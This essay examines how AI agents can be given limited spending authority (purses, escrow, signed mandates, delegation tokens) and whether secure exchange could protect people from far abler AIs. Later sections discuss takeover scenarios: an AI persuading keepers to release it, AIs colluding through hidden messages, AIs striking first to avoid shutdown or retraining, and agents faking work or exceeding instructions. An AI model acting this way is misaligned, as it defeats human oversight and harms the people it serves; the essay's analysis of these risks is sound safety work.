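An agent that holds the private key to an ordinary Ethereum account can spend everything in it. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys newer accounts whose own code decides which transactions to accept. The owner of such an account can give an agent a key with an expiry date and a spending limit, which works much like Miller's caretaker. These tools are still new, and creating a basic account of this kind costs about 18 times as much as an ordinary transfer. Only 2 of the 13 proposed Ethereum standards aimed directly at AI agents had become final.

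### Forty dollars for a fuel pump

Suppose Ann's tractor has broken down and her agent has 200 dollars to get it repaired. The agent hires a helper, another AI agent that specialises in finding parts, and gives it 40 dollars to buy a fuel pump.

With purses, Ann's agent moves 40 dollars into a new purse, keeps 160, and sends the helper a reference to the new purse. The helper finds a pump for 38 dollars. It puts the 38 dollars into an escrow exchange, and the seller puts in a claim ticket, which entitles the holder to collect one pump from a warehouse. After the swap, Ann's agent still has a reference to the new purse, so it can take back the remaining 2 dollars and finish with 162.

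The helper could instead have moved all 40 dollars to a purse of its own and disappeared. A more careful agent would keep the money and give the helper a forwarding object that can only start an escrow exchange for one pump, at up to 40 dollars, with the ticket going to Ann's agent. The helper could still choose a bad seller, but it could not move the money to its own purse.

With mandates, no money moves until a seller submits a charge. Ann signs a mandate that lets her agent spend up to 200 dollars on repairs by Friday. The agent signs a narrower one that lets the helper buy one fuel pump today for at most 40 dollars. The seller checks the signatures and sends both mandates to Ann's card company with a charge for 38 dollars. If the charge is within the limits of both mandates, the company pays the seller and bills Ann.

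| What goes wrong | Purse and escrow | Signed mandate |
|---|---|---|
| The helper tries to spend 60 dollars | The payment fails because the purse holds only 40 | The payment fails if the card company checks the limit |
| The helper pays an accomplice who has no pump | Ann loses up to 40 dollars, unless the helper had only the forwarding object | The payment succeeds if the accomplice poses as a parts dealer, but Ann can dispute it |
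| The seller sends nothing | Without a ticket, the escrow returns the money. If the warehouse refuses a real ticket, Ann must pursue the seller | Ann disputes the charge, and the card company may recover the money from the seller |
| The helper buys a pump that doesn't fit | The exchange succeeds, and Ann bears the loss unless the contract names an arbitrator | The payment succeeds, and it is unclear who should bear the loss |
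| A thief copies the helper's purse reference or mandate | The thief can take up to 40 dollars | The thief also needs the helper's private key, if the seller checks for it |

The purse prevents overspending by itself, but somebody has to check that the mandate's limit is kept. As with AGENTCAP's tokens, several mandates can each stay within a limit and together exceed it. If Ann's agent signs 40-dollar mandates for ten helpers, the card company must add up the charges to keep the total within 200 dollars. With a purse, the agent would have run out of money after paying five helpers.

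Tomašev and colleagues find that AP2 is good at authorising payments but cannot check the quality of the work. It also lacks built-in escrow, staged payments and a way to claw money back, so a mandate is mainly a record of permission. Developers who want to release money only after a successful job must add their own code or an outside smart contract.

But that record works together with the card system, which lets buyers dispute a charge and sometimes moves the loss to the seller or a bank. A purse has no such system, so although Ann can lose at most 40 dollars, she may have to bear the whole loss herself. For a pump from an unknown seller, her best choice would be a mandate that pays into escrow.

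### Purchases that nobody wanted

In 2026 the debate about agents' purchases shifted from theft to bad judgement. Wagman imagines a user who asks an agent to plan a family holiday for 5,000 dollars. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's agent that removes checked bags without notice. Every payment was authorised, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. Existing rules for card disputes may help, but they don't clearly establish who should bear the loss.

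In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel gives a different example. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than 30 dollars but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account, the payment service's records show a charge, and only the AI provider's records contain the instruction not to buy. All the records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

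Capabilities would help with only one of these examples. The shirt agent could buy because it had an access token that the user might have approved weeks earlier, which is ambient authority. An agent that received a reference to the shop's catalogue but no purse could not have placed the order. The holiday agent needed the money to do its job, so giving it a purse with 5,000 dollars in it would not have prevented the same bad holiday.

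Luitel proposes turning the request into limits that every company can check, such as searching for no more than 15 minutes, making no purchases and not passing purchasing power to another agent. The user would approve these limits before the agent started. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require evidence linking different companies' records.

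A bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the customer authorised, a problem that a panel discussed at an industry conference in November (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions*, 2026). *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports that two industry leaders said in June that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer. A bank that watches for unusual behaviour may mistake Ann's agent for a thief, or a thief's agent for Ann's. In September a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details (Revell, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*, 2026).

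A separate purse would spare the bank some of this work. The purse would hold exactly the amount Ann had put at risk, so the bank could know that amount without knowing her instructions. Agent cards have a similar advantage over letting an agent log in to a customer's whole account.

It is still undecided who should pay for the remaining mistakes. On the November panel, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether major banks unfairly shift such losses to customers who let agents into their accounts.

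Wagman suggests asking which party could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it made companies that had not adopted chip technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. By Wagman's test, the AI provider should probably pay for the shirt. The holiday case is harder, because the user might have given vague instructions and the airline's agent might have taken advantage of them. Wagman doubts that the companies writing payment standards will settle the question, since each would prefer that someone else bear the loss.

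### Do agents need names as well as rights?

The AI agents working group at the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), which develops digital identity standards, makes a strong case for capabilities. In *Delegated Authority Evaluations*, Zagidulin and Caballero (2026) argue that agents break the assumptions behind accounts and access lists. An agent may exist for only seconds, so giving each one an account is impractical. The threat of punishment, which helps keep employees honest, doesn't deter software.

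They also argue that the only alternative to delegation is impersonation. If Ann pastes her own access token into an agent's instructions, her actions and the agent's look the same in the service's records, and she cannot revoke the agent's access without revoking her own. Alan Karp, a longtime capability researcher who contributed to the report, jokes about why agents must be able to pass on part of their authority. Without chains of delegation, he says, every private in the army is saying "Yes sir, Mr. President", and without attenuation (limiting the authority passed on), the private ends up with permission to launch nuclear weapons.

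Deville's *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale*, an article for the same foundation, argues that capabilities are not enough on their own. Suppose a company's 100 employees each use three AI assistants, and each assistant starts ten agents a day, making 3,000 agents a day. If one of them publishes private data, the company needs to find out which one did it, who started it and how to stop it without stopping the others. The service where the leak happened may belong to a different company with its own list of users, so the first company's internal name for the agent is of little use there.

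Deville gives two further reasons, both from leaders of the foundation's work on agents. The first is that the permissions an agent will need are hard to predict. Suppose an agent books a rental car to meet a flight, but the flight then becomes unavailable. The agent needs permission to cancel that car, but nobody could have granted it beforehand because the booking did not exist, and permission to cancel any booking would be too broad. The second is a "patchwork" problem. One source may give an agent permission to read and another may give it permission to write, and the agent may combine them in a way that neither source intended.

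Capabilities can handle the car rental well. In a language like E, the request that books the car can return a new object that represents the booking and has its own `cancel` operation. Whoever makes the booking therefore receives the right to cancel it, and nobody has to predict which rights will be needed. Deville's solution is nearly the same, except that the rental company's permission names the agent, so nobody else could use it.

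The patchwork problem is harder to solve. Names would let a service notice that one agent held both permissions, but only if somebody checked, and two agents could still pass the data to each other. TACIT addresses the problem more directly by restricting what code can do with a secret.

Supporters of capabilities reply that names can be attached to them when people want accountability. In 2007, Miller, Karp and James Donnelley described a protocol for doing this, called Horton. When Alice introduces Bob to Carol, Bob gets his own forwarding object, and Carol's side attributes whatever arrives through it to Bob. Carol can then blame Bob, or cut him off, without affecting Alice. Zagidulin and Caballero add that a short-lived agent's name can never identify the responsible party, because responsibility must be traced to the person or company that gave the agent its task. Deville reports a similar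 view from Karp, who thinks an identifier matters only because it lets others verify where an agent came from and what it can do.

The foundation's comparison of existing designs supports both sides. Only two capability formats, zCaps and UCANs, passed every test of delegation. Their holders can pass on narrower rights without contacting a server, and another organisation can verify the whole chain of delegation. Both formats only partly passed on accountability, because the names in a chain may be meaningless strings until somebody matches them to people. They also allow conditions but have no shared vocabulary for writing them. A related format, KYA-OS, defines two standard conditions, an expiry date and a maximum amount. These would cover the helper's 40-dollar limit but not the requirement that the pump fit Ann's tractor.

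Revoking a permission across organisations remains difficult in every design compared. The party that checks the permission must somehow learn that it has been cancelled, and none of the designs defines what should happen when the network fails. Miller's dead man's switch would end the permission in that case, but it would also stop honest agents.

Zagidulin and Caballero also reject bearer rights, which work for anyone who knows the secret, as E's references between machines do. They call these rights dangerous for agents because secrets turn up in logs and in the text a model reads, and a clever prompt may cause the model to reveal them. The formats they favour also require a private key, which should stay in software outside the agent.

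It does agree with capability designers that banning agents from passing on permissions is pointless. An agent that may not delegate can still forward another agent's requests as its own, so the ban hides delegation without preventing it.

Other designs start from identity and add delegation. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes one token to identify the user, another to identify the agent, and a third, signed by the user, to authorise the agent to act. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which expires. The distinction is useful for Ann because she may need to know next month who ran her helper, even if its right to spend 40 dollars ends tonight.

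### What Google DeepMind's proposals borrow

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues design a market in which agents hire other agents. They adopt the principle of least authority, cite Hardy's confused deputy, and propose "Delegation Capability Tokens" based on macaroons. An agent could use such a token to give a helper read-only access to one folder of a shared drive.

The contracts use escrow and arbitration much as earlier designs did. The customer puts the payment in escrow, and the agent doing the work posts a bond. If nobody objects within a set period, the agent gets paid. A customer who objects must post a matching bond. If software cannot resolve the dispute, a panel of people or AI agents decides who gets the money.

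The size of the bond strongly affects whether faking work is profitable. In a sample bid from the paper, an agent offers to do a job for 5 dollars with a bond of 50 cents. Suppose doing the job properly costs the agent 4 dollars in computing, leaving a profit of 1 dollar, while a convincing fake costs nothing. A fake earns 5 dollars if it goes unnoticed and loses 50 cents if the customer catches it. Leaving aside the agent's reputation, faking pays better than honest work unless customers catch at least 73% of fakes. With a 5-dollar bond, catching 40% would be enough.

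The paper recommends splitting work into pieces that somebody can check, such as code that must pass a test. Each agent would answer for the agents it hires, so if the helper's subcontractor causes a loss, Ann's claim is against the helper, which can seek compensation from the subcontractor. For long chains, the paper suggests points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. Since agents are not legal persons, these duties will have to fall on whoever runs them.

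The proposal departs from the property model by letting an agent keep its permissions only while its trust scores stay high enough. A sudden drop in reputation can cancel its tokens along the whole chain. This rule is a form of governance, like AGENTCAP's trust scores. It lets a market react quickly to a misbehaving agent, but attackers could also exploit it. The paper lists false complaints against a competitor among the threats to such a market, and under this rule they could make the competitor lose its permissions as well as its reputation.

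*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) draws less on capabilities and more on economics. It considers giving every user's agent the same amount of a special currency to bid for scarce resources such as computing power. This is meant to keep people with better agents from getting everything, though the paper concedes that better agents may also bid more cleverly. It also warns that agents trading faster than people can react could cause something like the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. It proposes automated overseers that can freeze transactions, with people reviewing the hardest cases.

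The two papers also differ on liability. The 2025 paper proposes holding a group of cooperating agents accountable as a single entity, much like a company. That might suit a failure that nobody can trace to one agent, but a chain of contracts works better when each agent has a clear task.

### Copies, restarts and crowds

Rights that work for whoever holds them have an advantage when the holder is software that anyone can copy. Suppose the helper's operator makes 1,000 copies of it, each with the same reference to the 40-dollar purse. Together they can still spend only 40 dollars. If the system instead gave each agent a 40-dollar limit, the copies could spend 40,000 dollars. If all the copies shared one name, the limit would hold, but the records would not show which copy spent the money.

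The advantage applies only to exclusive rights such as money. If all 1,000 copies held a plain reference to a database of parts, they could all query the database at once, unless its owner used something like Szabo's tickets.

Restarts can cause duplicate purchases. Suppose the helper buys the pump, crashes, and restarts from a backup made an hour earlier. It has no record of the purchase, so it tries to buy another pump. The second purchase fails because the purse has only 2 dollars left. A mandate for one pump would also block it, provided that the card company has a record of the first charge. But if Ann's agent had put 80 dollars in the purse to allow for an expensive pump, the helper might have bought two. A one-use invitation to the escrow exchange would be safer than a limit on the amount.

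Capabilities also suit large numbers of temporary agents. Ann's agent can give a purse to a helper that will exist for 15 minutes, without opening an account for it. However, the seller then learns only that the helper can pay. That is enough for a swap of dollars for shares, which the escrow agent can check completely, but not for a job whose quality becomes clear only later.

### Finding a partner and judging the work

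Capabilities don't help Ann's agent find the helper, because somebody has to introduce the two. Tomašev and colleagues propose markets where agents advertise jobs and others bid. Xia and colleagues describe a proposed Ethereum standard with public registries for agents' identities, their reputations and checks on their work. Somebody has to decide what goes into these shared institutions, as AMIX did when it published its sellers' histories.

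*Virtual Agent Economies* suggests recording reputation in verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that an agent can show to strangers. A marketplace might certify that the helper has completed 500 orders. Ann's agent can check the signature, but it still has to trust the marketplace to be honest. Reputation is a poor fit for a bearer right because it has to belong to a particular agent or company, and it would be worthless if anyone could copy or buy it.

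Even an accurate record can mislead, because agents can improve their scores by accepting only easy jobs, as Tomašev and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper. Copying also makes records less reliable, because the agent that filled 500 orders well may have been running on a better model than the one that answers today.

The most basic threat is a Sybil attack, in which one person creates many identities that appear unrelated and uses them to praise one another or to collect benefits meant for separate people. A mint can prevent anyone from forging the special currency that Tomašev and colleagues proposed in 2025, but it cannot detect whether 1,000 purses belong to 1,000 users or to one. The paper therefore suggests proof of personhood, which verifies that an account belongs to a unique person, for instance through an iris scan or the word of people already in the system.

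That would stop one person from collecting 1,000 shares of the currency. It is less useful for judging the helper, because a parts company may have good reasons to run 1,000 agents, and its customers don't need each agent to represent a different person. They need to know which company will refund them if the pump doesn't fit, or to see a bond large enough to cover the refund.

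## Could capability-secured exchange keep people safe among far abler AIs?

A refund or a bond protects Ann because some company is responsible for the agent she dealt with, and a court can make that company pay. Neither helps if an AI is so capable that no company or court can control it. In *Gaming the Future*, Duettmann, Miller and Peterson argue that people could live safely even among such AIs, as long as trade was the only way to get what others have. Allison Duettmann runs the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit that Christine Peterson co-founded, and Mark Miller designed E. Duettmann (2024) posted an updated version online.

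Duettmann, Miller and Peterson were responding to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared that one AI would suddenly outstrip everyone else and therefore wanted to give it good goals from the start. The three doubt that anyone can settle in time what good goals are, since philosophers have argued about it for thousands of years.

### The argument in steps

Put together from the book and an earlier paper by the same three authors, the argument runs roughly like this:

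1. Civilization already coordinates many intelligences with different goals, mostly through voluntary exchange.
2. Engineers can build computers that no attacker can break into, however intelligent.
3. Parties that watch one another can stop any one of them from using physical force.
4. No single party is large relative to the rest.
5. An AI that can neither steal nor conquer has to trade for what it wants, whatever its goals are.

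*9. Welcome New Players*, the AI chapter of Foresight Institute's book, concludes that with capability-secured exchange, people wouldn't need to work out what AIs should want before living among them: "we need not worry about their goal structure". On this view, an AI's drive to gather resources would be no more alarming than a company's drive for profit.

### Has civilization already managed superintelligences?

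In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann count companies and governments as superintelligences because they solve problems that no individual could. They reuse a thought experiment in which somebody passes problems and rewards through a window into a closed box. A box of algae and fish can solve very few of the problems, a person can solve more, and an industrial civilization can solve vastly more. Since civilization has lived with these powerful institutions for centuries, they think it has already met a challenge of the kind AIs will pose.

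Duettmann (2025), in *2. Skim the Manual*, explains why powerful parties keep to the rules. Two armies may settle on a river as their border because each expects the other to accept it. Game theorists call this a Schelling point. Neither American party thinks the Constitution is ideal, but both fear what a convention to rewrite it might produce, so it survives. Duettmann thinks voluntary exchange works the same way, because a party that cheats sets a precedent that others can use against it.

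An obvious weakness of the comparison with companies is that companies consist of people. A company can't make a million copies of its best engineer, and its staff can refuse orders or talk to the press. Peterson and colleagues grant that companies work at human speed on any task they can't divide. Foresight Institute grants that much of civilization's stability comes from people being bad at hiding their motives, and calls the prospect of AIs with no such limit "frightening".

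Parties with nothing to bargain with have fared worse. The same chapter blames cruelty to animals on the lack of an arrangement for voluntary dealings between species. But people had little reason to create one, because cattle couldn't make offers or fight back. People might one day be in the cattle's position with AIs.

### Security that does not depend on the attacker's intelligence

Most defences get weaker as attackers get cleverer, but a mathematical proof of security does not. If no sequence of requests will let a program read a certain file, even a more intelligent attacker won't find one that works. Peterson and colleagues conclude that a system with a sound proof of security would remain secure against a superintelligent AI, even if people had built the system years earlier.

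Their main example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and communication and leaves everything else to ordinary programs. seL4 gives programs access to memory and to each other only through capabilities. Its developers wrote about 10,000 lines of code and spent roughly 20 person-years on a computer-checked proof, some 200,000 lines long, that the code does what its specification describes. Further proofs show that, in certain configurations, no program can read or change another's data without a capability that allows it. Professional attackers tried to break the system in an exercise for the US military and failed.

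The proofs assume that the processor behaves as described and that the start-up code is correct. They also don't cover secrets leaked by how long an operation takes. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that let programs on many ordinary processors read data they had no permission to read. The fault was in the chips, so a kernel could follow its specification exactly and still leak data.

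A manufacturer could also build in a backdoor. Peterson and colleagues suggest running an open processor design on reprogrammable chips and randomizing its layout on each chip, so that nobody could corrupt most of them without leaving signs visible under a microscope. They estimate that this would reduce performance by at least a factor of ten. They also think that security measures rarely catch on even when they reduce performance by as little as 3 percent.

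Even a perfect kernel would enforce unwise grants, and today's AI agents often receive very broad ones. Connections between machines are weaker still. No attacker can feasibly guess a long Swiss number, because there are too many possibilities to try. But the number is encrypted when it crosses the network, and a clever enough attacker might find a fast way to solve the mathematical problems that the encryption relies on. Mathematicians believe that no fast method exists for the best schemes, but they have not proved it.

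By 2026, AI had changed both attack and defence. Peterson and colleagues had predicted software that would discover new flaws during an attack. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release publicly. AI systems have also learned to write very long computer-checked proofs, including proofs of famous open problems in mathematics, so proofs like seL4's may become practical for much more software.

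A small checking program rejects any invalid step in such a proof, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote it. They still need to understand the specification, because an AI could prove that a program meets a specification that leaves out something important.

The larger obstacle is the software already in use. Peterson and colleagues want secure systems to develop alongside the old ones and gradually replace them, as personal computers replaced mainframes. They doubt that a disaster would speed this up, because frightened organisations tend to spend more on the familiar methods that have just failed. So the premise that engineers can build secure systems is sound, but it is much less convincing that people will be using them when far abler AIs arrive.

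### When one party grows too large

The argument depends heavily on the condition about size. According to Foresight Institute, people can no longer count on voluntary exchange once one party grows so large that "the rest of the world is not much bigger". Such a party has little to fear from everyone else combined.

Trade alone won't keep the condition true. Suppose one AI owns 1 percent of the world's wealth and doubles its holdings every year, while everyone else's wealth doubles every 20 years. The AI will own half of everything in about seven years without breaking any rules.

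Counting AIs does not reveal how many separate parties there are. Salib and Goldstein note that a million copies of one system, with the same goals and the ability to coordinate, would act as a single decision-maker. They think the first AI of human-level ability might have no real rivals.

Duettmann hopes that coalitions would restore the balance. Her model is the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, which ended a religious war in Europe and obliged outside powers to defend the settlement. But to shrink an AI that had only traded, a coalition would have to take its property or forbid its trades. Somebody would also have to decide how large is too large. Such governance would override the property rights that the rest of the argument relies on.

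A sudden leap in ability would leave no time for coalitions to form. Peterson and colleagues agree with Bostrom that such a leap is more likely and more dangerous than a gradual rise. But they argue that if people could control the first such AI well enough to give it good goals, they could instead use that control to spread the technology among many parties with different ends. This is a fair answer to someone who expects to control the AI, but it doesn't help if nobody can. Handing out copies of one badly behaved system also would not create a variety of goals.

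### Checking physical force

Secure software doesn't protect people from physical attacks, such as those by drones. Foresight Institute's *7. Defend Against Physical Threats* proposes "active shields", networks of sensors and defensive machines owned by many parties who distrust one another. The sensors would encrypt their recordings and reveal them only when they detected a danger the parties had agreed to watch for, much as a bomb-sniffing dog reacts only to the explosives in a bag. If one party's machines attacked somebody, the others' machines would act together to stop them.

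The watchers could see an attack, but if one of them secretly copied private data, the others might never find out. The sensor readings would also have to match the physical world, which is as hard to ensure for a weapons laboratory as it was for RealT's houses.

The chapter acknowledges two bigger problems. Whoever could deploy a shield first might use it to dominate everybody else, so rivals would have reason to attack before it was ready. The authors have "no simple answer" to this. They also worry that building a shield could amount to an irreversible military conquest. They would still try to build one, because they expect automated surveillance and weapons to arrive regardless, and without a shield those would have no internal controls.

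This looks like the weakest premise. Engineers can prove a kernel secure without anyone's cooperation, but a shield needs the United States and China to give up much of their military power together. A far abler AI might also design weapons that no existing sensors could detect. It might not even need its own weapons, since it could blackmail or pay people who had them.

### Persuasion

Bostrom warned that an AI confined to a secure computer and able to communicate only by text might persuade its keepers to release it. Peterson and colleagues cannot rule this out, but write that "this degree of human gullibility does not seem plausible to us". They suggest experiments to measure human gullibility.

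People who trade with far abler AIs would have a harder job than a keeper whose only instruction is never to open the door, because they would deal with the AIs all the time and their role would be to agree to trades. Suppose an AI persuades Ann to sell her house for a tenth of its value. Nobody has broken into anything, the escrow exchange works perfectly, and the sale is voluntary under the rules. An altered web page was enough to mislead the staff at Bybit, and a far abler AI could presumably mislead people more effectively.

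Foresight Institute expects people to have AI assistants that know their goals and negotiate for them. An assistant would help Ann only if it served her interests, and she would be no better at judging its advice than at judging the original offer. So what AIs want still matters, though less, because Ann needs only honest advice about one contract rather than a perfect ruler for the world, and she could compare the advice of several competing assistants.

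Peterson and colleagues list six ways to keep an agent to its task. Capabilities provide one of them, limiting what the agent can do. The other five are choosing the agent carefully, inspecting how it works, explaining the request, rewarding good work and monitoring the results.

### Collusion among AIs

Competing assistants protect Ann only if they don't work together against her. Foresight Institute describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI had confidential bad news about Microsoft. When somebody asked about investing in Microsoft, the AI mentioned clouds on the horizon. The remark meant nothing to human readers, but another AI worked out the bad news from it and changed its investment decision.

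Capabilities can isolate two programs from each other if no chain of references connects them. But AIs that trade have to exchange messages, and an innocent-looking message can carry hidden information or even, as Miller had conceded, permissions.

AIs may also trust each other more easily than they trust people. Foresight Institute cites research by Andrew Critch and colleagues on programs that can read one another's code. If one program can prove how another will act, the two may cooperate where people would expect a trick. The authors hope people can use such programs to make binding agreements of their own, but they warn that AIs might end up "out-cooperating humans".

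In this argument, a hundred colluding AIs count as one large party. They could stop checking one another's machines and still look like a hundred separate traders to outsiders.

### Gains from trade are not a living

Even if nobody attacks, deceives or colludes, people still need something to sell. Foresight Institute's answer is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. For example, suppose a machine run by an AI and a man named Bob can each spend an hour either writing programs or inspecting roofs.

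| Worker | Programs written in an hour | Roofs inspected in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | 100 | 100 |
| Bob | 1 | 10 |

For each roof the machine inspects, the AI gives up one program the machine could have written. Bob gives up only a tenth of a program per roof. If the AI gives Bob half a program per roof, he gets five programs for an hour of inspections, instead of the one he could have written in that time. The AI gets ten roofs inspected for five programs instead of ten. Both are better off, although the machine is better than Bob at both jobs.

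This guarantees Bob a gain, but the gain may be too small to feed him. If the machine costs a dollar an hour to run, it can inspect a roof for one cent, so nobody will pay Bob more than a cent per roof. He can then earn at most ten cents an hour. That is ten times what he would make by writing programs, so comparative advantage still holds, but ten cents an hour won't buy lunch. Lunch might even become more expensive, because AIs would compete with farms for land and energy.

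Bob's wage depends on how scarce machines are. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI's time may become so valuable that the AI will leave less valuable tasks to people for longer than many expect. This is plausible while chips and electricity are scarce. As people or AIs build more machines, the cost of an hour of machine time falls, and Bob's wage falls with it.

*Gaming the Future*, by Peterson and colleagues, appeals to comparative advantage. Elsewhere, they expect human skills to have "little or no economic value" and want people to live from capital instead. They take up Eric Drexler's proposal for an "Inheritance Day", on which everyone alive would receive an equal, tradable share of the unclaimed resources in space. Trusts would release most of this wealth gradually, because few people have experience managing so much. Returns on capital should be very high in an economy run by AIs,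 so even a small share might support a family. Peterson and colleagues concede that nobody has worked out what an equal share of space is.

This plan suits the problem better, because it doesn't require Bob to be useful. But he cannot visit his asteroid or keep a mining machine off it. As with the tractor registered in New York, his title has value only to the extent that whoever is there is willing to honour it.

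### Giving AIs rights of their own

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, ask what would make an AI prefer peace. They consider AIs that have different goals from people, can plan strategically, and are strong enough that neither side could be sure of winning a fight. The law now treats an AI as its owner's property. A company that found its AI pursuing the wrong goals would want to shut it down or retrain it, and the authorities would back the company. This would give the AI reason to strike first, and people who understood this would have reason to strike before it did.

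Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game, in which only the order of the payoffs matters and not the exact numbers.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **The AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against a hostile one. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though both would have got 3,000 by staying peaceful.

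Threatening the AI with punishment won't help, since it already expects people to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein also reject giving it only protective rights, such as a right not to be deleted. Suppose a successful attack is worth 5,000, and people keep exploiting the AI but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 for obeying and they get 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting. But if a successful attack is worth only 3,999, no such bargain exists, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. People would also be constantly tempted to take the rights back, because every improvement for the AI would come out of their own share.

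Both sides gain from a contract. People might give an AI some computing power in return for a cure for a disease, for example. A treaty not to attack would be worthless, since after a successful attack nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. But courts can enforce millions of small bargains, and an AI that attacked would lose the gains from all future ones. Salib and Goldstein therefore want AIs to have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as corporations already do. They think political rights are probably unnecessary. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it.

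In the table, an AI gains 2,000 more from a surprise attack than from peace. If trade with people earns the AI another 100 a year, it will prefer peace only if it expects more than 20 years of trade. Even then, it will attack if it expects people to attack, because it would get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Trade makes peace possible, but each side must also believe that the other wants peace.

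Capabilities could make some of these bargains possible without new laws. An AI can already hold a purse and swap its contents for computing time through an escrow exchange. But whoever owns the computer can switch the AI off and keep the purse. Only the law, or a secure machine the owner does not control, could prevent that.

One objection to the proposal is that AIs would use their rights to grow rich and powerful, and so more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein answer that where the rights make any difference, they should on balance make conflict less likely. That may be true of an AI deciding whether to attack this year, but their answer does not address the AI that owns half of everything after seven years of honest trade, because by then the balance of power has changed.

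Another reply is that trade has not always prevented war. Salib and Goldstein point out that countries which depend on each other's trade seem less likely to fight, but Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914. They themselves mention the First World War as a possible case of a country attacking because it feared a rising rival. People facing AIs that improve every year could have the same fear.

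The most serious limit for people living among far abler AIs is that the model, as the paper acknowledges, doesn't cover an AI strong enough to defeat humanity reliably. Such an AI might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them. The paper suggests that comparative advantage could keep even very able AIs interested in trade. But an attack would give such an AI the land and computers that people own, and it would lose only what people would have produced later. If their future work is worth as little as Bob's roof inspections, and trade adds 1 a year instead of 100, the 20 years become 2,000. The AI would therefore have less reason to leave Bob alone when his wages are too low to feed him.

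### Would AIs keep respecting human property?

The remaining hope is that AIs would respect people's property to protect their own. If the strongest AIs seized what people owned, weaker AIs would have reason to worry that their property might be taken next. Duettmann's point about precedents applies here, because an AI that expects newer models to overtake it has a particular interest in rules that protect the weak.

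People might also own too little to be worth robbing. Suppose they hold 1 percent of all wealth and AIs hold the rest. The AIs could gain about 1 percent by seizing people's share. If the seizure had a 2 percent chance of starting a war among the AIs that destroyed half of all wealth, the expected loss would cancel the gain.

This reasoning assumes that AIs would find it hard to rob people without making their own property less secure. History suggests that the strong can manage this. European settlers in North America kept careful records of one another's land while taking land from the people who already lived there. "AIs keep their property and humans don't" is a simple rule, and AIs that could inspect each other's code might be able to guarantee that they wouldn't go on to rob one another.

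AIs could also take people's wealth without breaking the law. If they influenced governments, they could raise taxes on land until people had to sell, and if they issued the currency, they could devalue people's savings by creating more of it. The location of the 1 percent might also matter, because people's homes, farms and power stations are on Earth, where AIs would be building their first factories. A distant galaxy couldn't replace them in the early years.

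Foresight Institute replies that each AI would be a small player among many others, and would need the common rules to use what the others could do. That answer is reasonable only while each AI stays small relative to the rest. The institute does not claim to have a permanent solution, but thinks it would be enough to preserve a balance among many parties until later intelligences could improve on it. In the meantime it would rather strengthen people than weaken AIs, perhaps with technology that enhances the human brain. People who declined the enhancement, or could not afford it, would still depend on the goodwill of everyone else.
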